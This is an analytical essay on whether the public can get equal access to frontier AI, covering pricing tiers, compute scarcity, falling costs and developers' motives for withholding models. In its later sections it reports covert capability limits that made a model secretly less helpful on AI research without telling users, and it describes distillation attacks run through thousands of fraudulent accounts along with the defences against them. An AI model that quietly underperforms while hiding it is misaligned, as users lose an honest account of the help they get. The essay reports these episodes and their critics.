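# Can equal public access to advanced AI be guaranteed, and why do developers have reasons not to share it?

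## What equal access would mean, and who has what today

Equal access to advanced AI would mean that anyone, whatever their income or country, could use the most capable systems on the same terms. No such arrangement exists. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest systems, and together with their governments they decide who may use them, how much and from when. Some people want the law to change this, some expect competition to do it, and some think that certain abilities should stay restricted to a few. One source of the dispute is that intelligence is often worth most to its holder when rivals have less of it. For example, a trading firm gains more from an AI that spots mispriced shares if no other firm has one.

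Whether anyone could guarantee equal access depends on what exactly they would be sharing, so the machinery comes first.

### How a developer makes and runs a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not. It starts as an enormous set of random numbers. The developer splits a vast body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right tokens more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens requires many thousands of specialised chips and usually takes months. In a further round of training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the program strengthens the tendencies that produced good answers.

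The developer pays once for training, which produces a set of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a file of about a terabyte. Anyone with that file and suitable machines can run the model and alter it.

Running the model, by contrast, costs money with every request. To produce one token, the chips perform roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses. If it uses 100 billion weights, one token takes about 200 billion operations, and an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) takes about 200 trillion, not counting the work of reading the question. The chips and power that do this are called inference compute. A server handles many people's requests together, so one more user adds almost no cost while there is room. But each open conversation takes up some of the chips' memory, and when the memory is full, the next user must wait or the company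 must switch on another server. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about ten kilowatts at full load.

The cost of a request also depends on how long the model works on it. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) had OpenAI's newest frontier model draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several effort settings. The drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at the maximum. These are OpenAI's prices rather than its costs, but OpenAI charges by the token, so the maximum setting took roughly eight times as much computation.

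### The levels of access

Free chat is the lowest level of access. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, people who use ChatGPT for free get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited everyday text conversations, separate limits on files, images and voice, and advertisements in some countries. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the unlimited conversations in August. Luna belongs to an older generation than the models OpenAI sells to subscribers. Anthropic's rival product, Claude, has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's comparison of its plans, free users get the Sonnet and Haiku models within limits, but not the two stronger lines, Opus and Fable.

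ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro each cost $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, but they offer different access to advanced models. Plus subscribers can choose GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT's Work and Codex tools. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) checked OpenAI's pages for each plan and found no mention of the new models for Free users or for Go, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* priced at $8 a month in the United States. Claude Pro subscribers must pay for each use of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, on top of their subscription, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

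More expensive plans give more access. Claude's $100 Max plan allows five times the usage of Pro, and subscribers may use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. The Ultra plan, which costs $200 according to AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, allows ten times Pro's weekly usage. OpenAI sells its Pro plan at $100, $200 and $500 a month. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only the $500 version includes the fastest service on the company's strongest models. Even these customers are not guaranteed a fixed amount of usage. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* states that the company may add further caps "to manage capacity".

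Businesses and programmers mostly use an API, a paid connection through which their own software uses a model that stays on the provider's computers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs the same. At that rate, the $20 of a basic subscription would buy half a million tokens of output, perhaps 375,000 words. That would cover very little of the work for which companies now buy these models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model running engineering projects for days and directing more than a thousand subordinate AI agents, all of which use tokens. Customers who spend more also move up to tiers that let them use more tokens per minute. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 500,000 tokens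 a minute on the first paid tier and 2 million on the third.

Vetted access is the level above the API, where a developer lets only approved users have a model, or a version of it with fewer safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of one underlying model, sold at the same price. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology to prevent misuse. When they flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it instead: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Outside the guarded subjects, public and vetted access may be nearly equivalent. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos. But a security researcher without approval cannot make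 full use of the strongest model on Anthropic's price list, even by paying more.

Some developers, such as Moonshot AI in Beijing, publish their models' weights. Anyone may download a copy of Moonshot's Kimi models, which are called open-weight models for this reason, without a subscription or approval, and Moonshot cannot take the copy back. But users must supply their own inference compute, which costs money. Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, far too many for a laptop, so most people who want to use it rent a server or pay a company that has one.

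The last level, internal use, is not sold. It is a developer's use of its own models, including those it has not released. Before the public could buy access to Fable 5.2, it and Mythos 5.2 had helped Anthropic's engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and had put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours.

### Four things that could be equal

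Because access has so many levels, "equal access" needs to specify what should be equal. *Equitable Access, Control & Fair Competition*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), lists price, quality, volatility, restrictions on access, restrictions on building one's own models, and the ability to shape the output. For people who use AI rather than build it, most of these affect which model they get, how much they can use it, when they can use it, and what they manage to do with it.

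The model is the most obvious of these, and the one advertisements focus on. A student on free ChatGPT and a consultant on the $500 plan use different models. With Fable, though, two people can have accounts that use the same weights and still get answers of different quality to a question about viruses.

Differences in how much people can use a model are harder to see from outside, and may matter more for serious work. It would be odd to say that two law firms have equal access to Fable 5.2 if one can afford only a single conversation at a time and the other has a thousand agents reading every document in the case.

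Access also differs in timing. The release lag is the time between a developer's first use of a capability and the public's, and some outsiders wait longer than others. Willison (2026) records in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI gave the model to "a limited set of organizations" on September 3, 2026, with paying customers to follow within days. Governments can also affect when people get access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts how the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release in June. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Fable 5 came back on July 1. A group of American organisations had won government approval to use Mythos 5 again on June 26, while foreign partners were still waiting.

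Most people care about results, and no rule about access can equalise them. If a tenant and a landlord get the same amount of access to the same model at the same time, the landlord still has a lawyer to check the output, old contracts to give the model, and the money to act on its advice. The tenant may also be writing in a language that the training data barely covered, a problem that SCAI raises. Equal access could narrow or widen the gap between them, depending on whether the model can do the lawyer's job or only makes the lawyer faster.

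### A floor or parity

Equal access can mean either an access floor or parity. An access floor is a guaranteed minimum of AI for everyone, whatever others have. Parity means everyone gets the same AI, in the same amount and at the same time. People who point out that anyone can chat with GPT-5.6 Luna all day for free are talking about a floor, while people who complain that the public can't get what OpenAI's own engineers have are talking about parity. Both are right, and their claims are compatible.

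The two demands also fail in different ways. A floor allows the gap between those with the least access and those with the most to grow without limit. If the guarantee specifies a particular model, it becomes outdated within months, and if it specifies something "close to the best", it starts turning into parity. Parity doesn't set a level of access, so it would be fully met if nobody had any AI. It also requires a ceiling. If a government gave each of the world's 8.2 billion people a million tokens of Fable 5.2's output a month, parity would end as soon as one person paid for more. At list price, those tokens would cost about $330 billion a month, or nearly $4 trillion a year, though a buyer of that size would surely get a discount and [prices have been falling]().

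People today have something like a minimum level of access, but it isn't guaranteed. OpenAI tells free users that the default model and its limits can change over time, and Anthropic offers its free version only in "a supported location".

### Recipes, loaves and standing at concerts

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves as much of it for others. A recipe is non-rival because a neighbour can copy it without taking anything from the cook, whereas a loaf of bread is rival because two people cannot eat the same slice. A model's weights are non-rival too. A developer could copy them for every government and university on Earth and still have them intact, so if it keeps them to itself, the reason is commercial or a matter of safety.

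The scarce resource to be shared is inference compute. In July 2026 Anthropic kept Fable 5 in its Max plan but let subscribers spend only half of their allowance on it, just as a bonus period ended and the allowance shrank by a third. Pro subscribers got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay API prices. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, the company admitted that demand had been hard to manage. An earlier plan would have removed Fable 5 from subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed that plan to worries about computing capacity and wondered whether Anthropic would now have to cut back on training. If there is such a trade-off, the public competes for chips with other customers and with the training of the next model.

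A third kind of good is positional, meaning that its benefit comes from having more than rivals have and shrinks as they catch up. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about such goods in the 1970s. One person who stands up at a concert sees better, but when the whole audience stands, nobody sees better and everyone is less comfortable. Copying the weights or building more data centres can't give everyone this kind of advantage, because it consists of being ahead of others.

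Some uses of advanced AI keep their value when everyone has access, while others lose it. A correct diagnosis is worth as much to a patient when every other patient gets one too, so for uses like this a good minimum level of access would provide most of what people could want. A bidding strategy or an undiscovered flaw in a competitor's software loses its value once the other side has the same help. In these cases, a minimum level of access would still leave the weaker party at a disadvantage, and equal access would remove that disadvantage only by removing the stronger party's advantage. A developer therefore has a reason to withhold its best model if it could earn more by using it against competitors than by selling it to them, and cheaper chips would not remove that reason.

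## The case that competition will bring advanced AI to everyone

Developers sell their frontier models, and some people expect them to keep doing so because a company that has spent billions on training needs a great many customers to recover the cost. They also expect rivals to soon sell something as good for much less. Advanced AI would then spread the way mobile phones did, without any law requiring it.

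### Why a developer wants many customers

A developer pays the same for training whether ten people use the model or a billion. Suppose training costs $2 billion. That is $20 million each for 100 corporate customers, but only $20 each for 100 million subscribers, the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus. Each subscriber also costs something to serve, but anyone who pays more than that helps pay for training. So the developer has a reason to add cheaper plans until it reaches everybody who can cover the cost of their own use.

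A developer also has to sell quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball made this argument in June 2026 in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*, while criticising US government limits on who could use new models. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Ball writes that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months of broad availability. After that, better models appear, "competition emerges, and margins compress". If a model earns high margins for 20 weeks, a five-week delay removes a quarter of that period. A developer that chose to hold its model back would lose the same weeks of sales, though it might gain something from using the model internally.

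Ball also argues that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred companies that a government might approve, since each company would have to pay $1 billion. The builders are counting on customers all over the world. If most of the world couldn't buy, they would be left with debts and idle chips, and they would rather rent the chips out cheaply than earn nothing from them.

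OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), adds a political reason in *Our principles*. He argues that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), or people will hold that power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second, so he wants OpenAI to give "truly general AI" to as many people as it can. He admits that buying huge amounts of computing power on a relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explains the purchases partly as a way to drive costs down. He doesn't leave everything to the market, and says governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone can take part.

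The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out a gap in this argument. Altman contrasts a few powerful companies with a public that has access to AI, and never mentions a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could meet his goal even if a billion people depended on it. Ball's argument depends on rival providers, because without them nothing pushes profit margins down. Altman also writes that OpenAI may sometimes have to give up some of its users' empowerment for more "resilience" against AI's risks, so his principles state what the company intends, and it can revise them.

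### How many people use AI

The number of users is good evidence that developers want a mass market. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve pays. The paying total includes business accounts, while the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February covered only consumers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports about 9 million business users in February. Including those users, the number of paying users grew by about 70 percent in nine months, while weekly users grew by a third.

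The weekly figure of 1.2 billion users may be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its own study that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Even if the figure is accurate, it is about 15 percent of the world's population, and eleven in twelve of those people use the free version.

In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) says it offers ChatGPT for free so that everyone can participate in the opportunities AI creates. It adds that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, "mirroring the broader global workforce". That is a weak claim, because the great majority of the world's workers earn less than $100,000. If only slightly more than half of ChatGPT's users did, high earners would be heavily over-represented.

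### How fast prices fall

To measure whether AI is getting cheaper, researchers pick a level of performance, such as a certain score on a mathematics test, and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, the researchers compared the cost of completing tasks, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same job counts as cheaper. In February the group had estimated a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to get 27 percent of them right. In December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive,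 but the total cost was still about a third of what it had been eight months earlier, a rate of about fivefold a year.

Part of the fall comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Developers also train models to reason in fewer words, and each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per dollar.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to estimate how much of the fall in prices is due to competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the chips, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Among the rest, the price of a given score on a mathematics test fell 11.7-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, but only 4.7-fold for open-weight models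 alone. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 2.5, to shrinking profit margins. On a test of science questions the two figures were 5.3 and 4.6, so competition would explain little of that fall. The margins of error are wide, but technical progress seems to account for most of the fall in prices, and a monopolist could make the same progress and keep more of the savings.

Zhu's own estimate is much lower. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40 percent a year, and between January and July 2026 it didn't fall at all. Other reasonable ways of measuring capability gave falls of 29 to 59 percent. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar declines without adjusting for quality, with token prices halving every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

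These results can be partly reconciled. Zhu measured prices across the whole market rather than only the lowest ones, although even the prices of the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 to 57 percent a year. The larger difference is probably between the price per token and the price per task. If a new model charges the same per token but needs a fifth as many tokens, the task costs a fifth as much. Zhu also tried to measure the price per task and could not establish any fall, but the token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data.

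For someone who wants a job done, the cost per task is the better measure, but it may make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses its general abilities.

Prices also fall in steps. Zhu found that half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. The release of GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, brought another drop. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares Luna with the flagship from eleven weeks earlier, which cost $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. Luna costs $1 and $6, and it did at least as well on most tests of professional work and of acting as an agent. Nobody expects prices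 to keep falling fivefold every eleven weeks, which would be about 2,000-fold over a year. The yearly rates are therefore averages over long flat stretches and sudden drops.

### How long a user has to wait

A yearly rate can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose the best model costs P dollars a month, a user can pay b dollars, and the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor f each year. After t years, what was the best model's capability costs P divided by f to the power t. The user can afford it when that figure has dropped to b, which happens after

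t = ln(P/b) / ln(f) years.

With P = $200, b = $20 and f = 10, the wait is one year. The table gives the wait for the same $200 model at other rates, for a user with $20 a month and one with $2.

| Yearly fall in price | Estimate | Wait with $20 a month | Wait with $2 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, per task | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 1 year | 2 years |
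| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, per token | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The faster rates are encouraging for people with little money. If prices fall tenfold each year, someone with a tenth of the budget waits only one year longer. But if the budget, b, is zero, the wait is infinite. People who pay nothing have AI because advertisers and paying subscribers cover the cost, so b has to include whatever those others are willing to spend on them.

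The formula also shows why falling prices don't lead to equal access. The user with $20 gets a better model every year but stays a year behind, because the user with $200 has by then moved on to a newer one. Competition improves the model that $20 buys, but the gap between it and the best model stays the same only if the best model's price does too.

### The best model may keep getting dearer

*Cut Off*, a May 2026 piece by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that competition won't bring advanced AI to everyone. Leicht agrees that efficiency makes old capabilities cheap. He writes that the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had just restricted to selected companies, might cost very little in 2027. But that wouldn't make a successor, Mythos 2, cheaper than Mythos, and anyone competing with users of the best model needs the best model. Leicht also expects security worries and the US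 government to restrict access, but his economic argument doesn't depend on either.

Gundlach and colleagues found the pattern he describes. The price of reaching a fixed score fell, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. They warn that access to the best models may "concentrate among a smaller set of high-budget users and organizations".

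The wait gets longer if P, the price of the best model, rises. Suppose the best model costs $200 a month this year, $600 next year and $1,800 the year after, while the price of any fixed capability still falls tenfold a year. A user with $20 a month waits 12 months for the first model, almost 18 for the second and more than 23 for the third. The capability that $20 buys keeps improving, but each generation takes longer to fall to that price.

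Prices per token have risen much more slowly. The flagship that Luna matched cost $5 and $30 per million tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 cost $8 and $40. The number of tokens people use has changed more. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, cites a Microsoft Research finding that coding agents use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary query. It also reports that frontier models write more than 100,000 tokens per task on one benchmark of office work. At $40 per million, that is at least $4 a task, so $20 a month would buy no more than five tasks.

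People on a fixed budget may still benefit from much of the progress in AI. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a test constant, models improved only about half as fast on science questions as the record-holders did. On mathematics and software tests, however, the record-holders improved just 12 to 14 percent faster than models at a constant cost. The software figure rests on very few models, and the data end in November 2025, before people could leave a model working for days.

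### What happens when the servers are full

Leicht's second argument is that developers don't always want another customer. Microsoft can sell one more software licence at almost no cost, so it gains from selling to everyone. But each new user of a frontier model takes up chips that another user could have had, so Leicht calls providing access "a zero-sum game". Suppose an hour on a server would earn $30 from people chatting and $90 from a bank's agents. If the company has spare servers, it serves both. If its servers are full, each hour it gives to people chatting costs it $60 in lost revenue. The need to recover training costs doesn't change this, because serving the bank recovers them faster.

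In that situation, Leicht expects one of two things. The US government might give American firms first claim on American-made tokens, much as an earlier proposal would have given them first refusal on American chips. Or customers might bid against each other until only those who earn the most from each token can afford to buy. He doubts that many governments or European businesses would be among them.

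The evidence from 2026 supports him on the best models more than on AI in general. Leicht wrote that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was looking for space in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Two months later, in July, Anthropic reduced how much its subscribers could use Fable 5, one of its strongest models. In November, an overview of AI chips in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still showed demand exceeding supply. But in August, OpenAI had made everyday text conversations unlimited for free users.

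Leicht also predicted that unlimited API access to the best models would become the exception. In December 2026 anyone can still buy GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2 through an API, with safeguards and limits on tokens per minute. He was closer in predicting that new models would reach everyone within months but that many people wouldn't have enough tokens to use them well. A Claude Pro subscriber who has to pay extra for every use of Fable is in roughly that position.

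Whether the shortage lasts depends on whether supply can catch up with demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The capacity to run agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, because chips' memory and connections also improved. Epoch AI expects that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But demand is growing too. The value of the coding-agent work used by OpenAI's own researchers has recently been doubling about every month. That can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but even a few more months at that rate would exceed the growth in chips.

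Leicht's main remedy is to build more data centres, which is also what Altman wants. Leicht also suggests that countries outside the United States offer American companies cheap energy in return for a contractual right to frontier models. A company that broke the contract would lose the electricity for a data centre it had already paid for. This would give a country more security than competition does, but only if the country has energy to offer.

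Some rivals may also depend on access to the leaders' models, a problem that more chips would not solve. Leicht cites reports that developers six to nine months behind the leaders, such as China's DeepSeek, have kept up partly by distilling the leaders' models, which requires broad access to their APIs. Distillation helps create the competition that Ball describes, but it also gives the leaders a reason to check customers more strictly and restrict what they can use. If the leaders manage to prevent it, they will be able to charge high prices for each model for longer. If the yearly fall in price slowed from tenfold to fivefold as a result, the user with $20 a month would wait 17 months instead of 12.

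## The case that developers will keep the best AI for themselves

Ball, Altman and Leicht disagree about who will get the best models, but they all assume developers will sell them to somebody. Others doubt this will last. If a model is good enough at trading shares or writing software, its owner may earn more by using it for that work than by renting it out at $40 per million tokens. The public would still get AI, probably very good AI, but the owner would keep a better model for itself.

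A developer could have four reasons to keep its best AI for itself. An advantage is worth less when rivals have it too. Customers can use a model's answers to copy the model. A model that speeds up AI research helps whoever has it build the next one. And a developer with a model that its customers lack can take over their markets. These reasons should be considered separately because a developer can address some of them while still selling to most people.

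### What an edge is worth when two firms have it

Suppose a share costs $100 in London and $101 in New York, and only one firm has software that detects the difference. The firm can buy in London, sell in New York and make almost $1 a share. If a second firm gets the same software, the two outbid each other in London and undercut each other in New York until the gap is perhaps 20 cents. They then split a much smaller total profit.

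The same reasoning shows when a developer should sell access to a model. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year in some market if it alone has the model, while two firms with the model earn 30 each. The developer is already in that market, and a rival asks to buy access. The rival would pay at most 30, since that is all it would earn. But the sale would cut the developer's own earnings from 100 to 30, a loss of 70. No price suits both, so the developer refuses.

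In general, if a sole user earns M and each of two users earns D, the rival will pay up to D and the owner loses M − D. They can agree on a price only if

D ≥ M − D, or 2D ≥ M.

Selling a rival access to the AI makes financial sense only if the two firms together would earn at least as much as the developer would alone, and often they would. If the developer would earn 100 alone, but the rival serves customers whom the developer doesn't reach, the two firms might earn 60 each with both using it. Any fee between 40 and 60 would then leave both better off. Refusing makes sense when the firms compete for the same money, as in trading or bidding for the same contract.

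The answer also changes if another developer will supply the rival with an equally good model. The rival then enters the market whatever the owner does, so the owner loses its 70 either way and may as well collect a fee, although competition between the two suppliers will probably push that fee well below 30. Whether the two suppliers could agree to withhold their models is a harder question.

Selling also pays if the developer would never compete in the market, because it then doesn't give up the 70. But it might not sell to everyone, since with these numbers one buyer would pay up to 100 to be the only one, while two buyers would pay a total of 60. The first buyer would want a contract guaranteeing exclusivity, because the developer could otherwise take the 100 and then earn another 30 from a second customer. So access can be unequal even if the developer never uses the model itself.

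Much therefore depends on which markets a developer could enter. The owner of a shopping centre could run every shop in it, but hardly any owner does, because running a good shoe shop takes skills and suppliers that a landlord doesn't have. Economists call these skills and suppliers complementary assets. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argued in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that control over complementary assets such as computing power and private data would do more than secrecy or patents to decide who profits from AI. They expected newcomers to end up building applications on the models of large technology companies, which own these assets.

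In some industries, though, the customers own assets that are hard to copy. A drug company has laboratories, trial sites and people who know how to get a medicine approved. A developer with an excellent model for designing molecules would need years to build all that, so it would probably sell to drug companies or partner with one. It could more easily enter trading, which requires money, a connection to the exchange and a better forecast than everyone else's, or software, which requires even less and for which it already employs programmers.

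### Answers that train a rival

A developer that sells a model's answers also sells training material, because rivals can train their own models on those answers, a practice called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers.

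The fees from such customers are far smaller than what the developer may lose. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $640,000 at $40 per million tokens, the current price of the best models. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of a frontier training run at nearly $1 billion. A distiller still needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on, but if the answers save it even 1 percent of the cost of a training run, it gets back more than fifteen times what it paid. The developer can't charge distillers more because it doesn't know which customers they are.

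Nobody has established how much distillation has helped the companies that use it. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese firms, including Alibaba. It described distillation as the core of their development strategy and said that it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses, has also given figures, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither its figures nor the agencies' measure how much of China's AI depends on distillation.

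If distillation were impossible to stop, developers could protect their models only by not selling access to them, but Anthropic has so far found a less drastic measure. By October 2026 it had restricted access to Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. This reasoning is valuable to distillers because it shows how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens extracted.

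These measures also affect honest customers, who can see less of how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it used a classifier (a program that sorts requests) to send suspected distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and any such program will sometimes flag honest customers by mistake. Still, Anthropic kept selling its models, so distillation seems to be a better reason for hiding part of a model's output than for withholding the model, at least until distillers find a way around the new defences.

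### A model that helps to build its successor

*The Hidden AI Frontier* gives a competitive reason for developers to withhold AI that can do research: "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" AI Frontiers gives the example of Google, where AI was writing more than a quarter of new code by 2025. Google's engineers also had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that outsiders could not buy.

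A developer could extend its lead greatly by keeping its best model to itself. Suppose it is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and its new model doubles the speed of AI research. If it doesn't share the model, then over the next year it does two years' work at the old pace while the rival does one, and its lead grows from four months of work to sixteen. If it sells the rival access, both work twice as fast and the lead stays at four. The rival's fees would have to make up for the twelve months of lead the developer gave up, and a developer that hopes to reach superintelligence first would probably refuse any sum the rival could pay.

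Doubling is only an assumption. BestHub, an industry site, reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4 made training code run three times as fast, and Mythos Preview, before its release, made it run 52 times as fast. The speedup for research as a whole is certainly much smaller than 52-fold, because making one piece of code faster is a small part of research, which also involves choosing experiments and waiting for chips to finish them.

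The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this motive will eventually outweigh the others. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that for a leading developer, the drawbacks of releasing its best model will grow while the benefits shrink. To release a model, staff have to do work that internal research doesn't need, such as building safeguards and interfaces, dealing with lawyers and cloud companies, and training the model in tasks like making slides. Each new release may also anger people whose jobs it threatens. The income from another few months of sales looks small beside what the company could earn by reaching superintelligence first. Patel also notes that as research speeds up, the same delay in release means a bigger gap in ability between internal and public models.

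Patel's argument is weakest on money. Research on this scale needs enormous numbers of chips, and someone has to pay for them before superintelligence arrives. A company that earned nothing from its best model would have to persuade investors to make up the lost revenue. They might agree if they believed in the payoff from superintelligence as firmly as Patel thinks the companies do.

A developer can also sell a model to everybody but make it worse at AI research, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage about this from the model's system card, the technical document that Anthropic published with it. When Fable detected work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips, interventions hidden from the user made its help less effective. Anthropic expected this to affect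 about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than one organisation in a thousand.

Anthropic's contracts already prohibited much of this work. The essay quotes consumer terms that forbid customers from developing "any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models. Read literally, the clause could cover a student's machine learning homework. But contracts mostly restrain people who intend to follow them, and Anthropic wrote that the hidden limits would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

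Researchers objected within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to cutting-edge models in this way. Dean Ball, who elsewhere argues that developers need customers all over the world, said the limits gave new weight to the claim that talk of AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the day after the release, and Fortune (2026) reported that the model would now openly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. People whose work was flagged could now see the restriction, but they still couldn't use the best model for that work. One reader of the essay was moved to the weaker model while checking the mathematics in someone else's paper.

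Anthropic said its reason was safety, because it feared speeding up developers who might not take the same precautions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports both this reason and critics' suspicion that Anthropic simply didn't want to help its competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, argued that a developer that wanted to slow AI down would stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic did the reverse. But a developer that sincerely believed it was more careful than its rivals would also keep the model for itself, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from its policy. The effect on a rival laboratory is the same either way. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that such features were "meaningfully changing the shape of access to frontier AI".

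### Competing with one's own customers

AI developers have clashed with their customers most over programming tools. Companies such as Cursor and Windsurf built popular coding assistants on models they paid Anthropic and other developers to use. In February 2025, Anthropic launched its own coding assistant, Claude Code.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all of the Claude 3 capacity that Windsurf bought from it directly, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, quoted in DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports of OpenAI buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell its model to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing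 power.

Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude to avoid supplying OpenAI, a rival developer. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on its release day, although they competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code. Windsurf's users could also still use Claude Sonnet 4 by paying Anthropic directly for access. If Anthropic had wanted the market for coding tools to itself, it would have cut off Cursor first. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw access quickly and will do so to keep its model from another developer. It is weak evidence that developers want to deny their models to the companies that build products on them.

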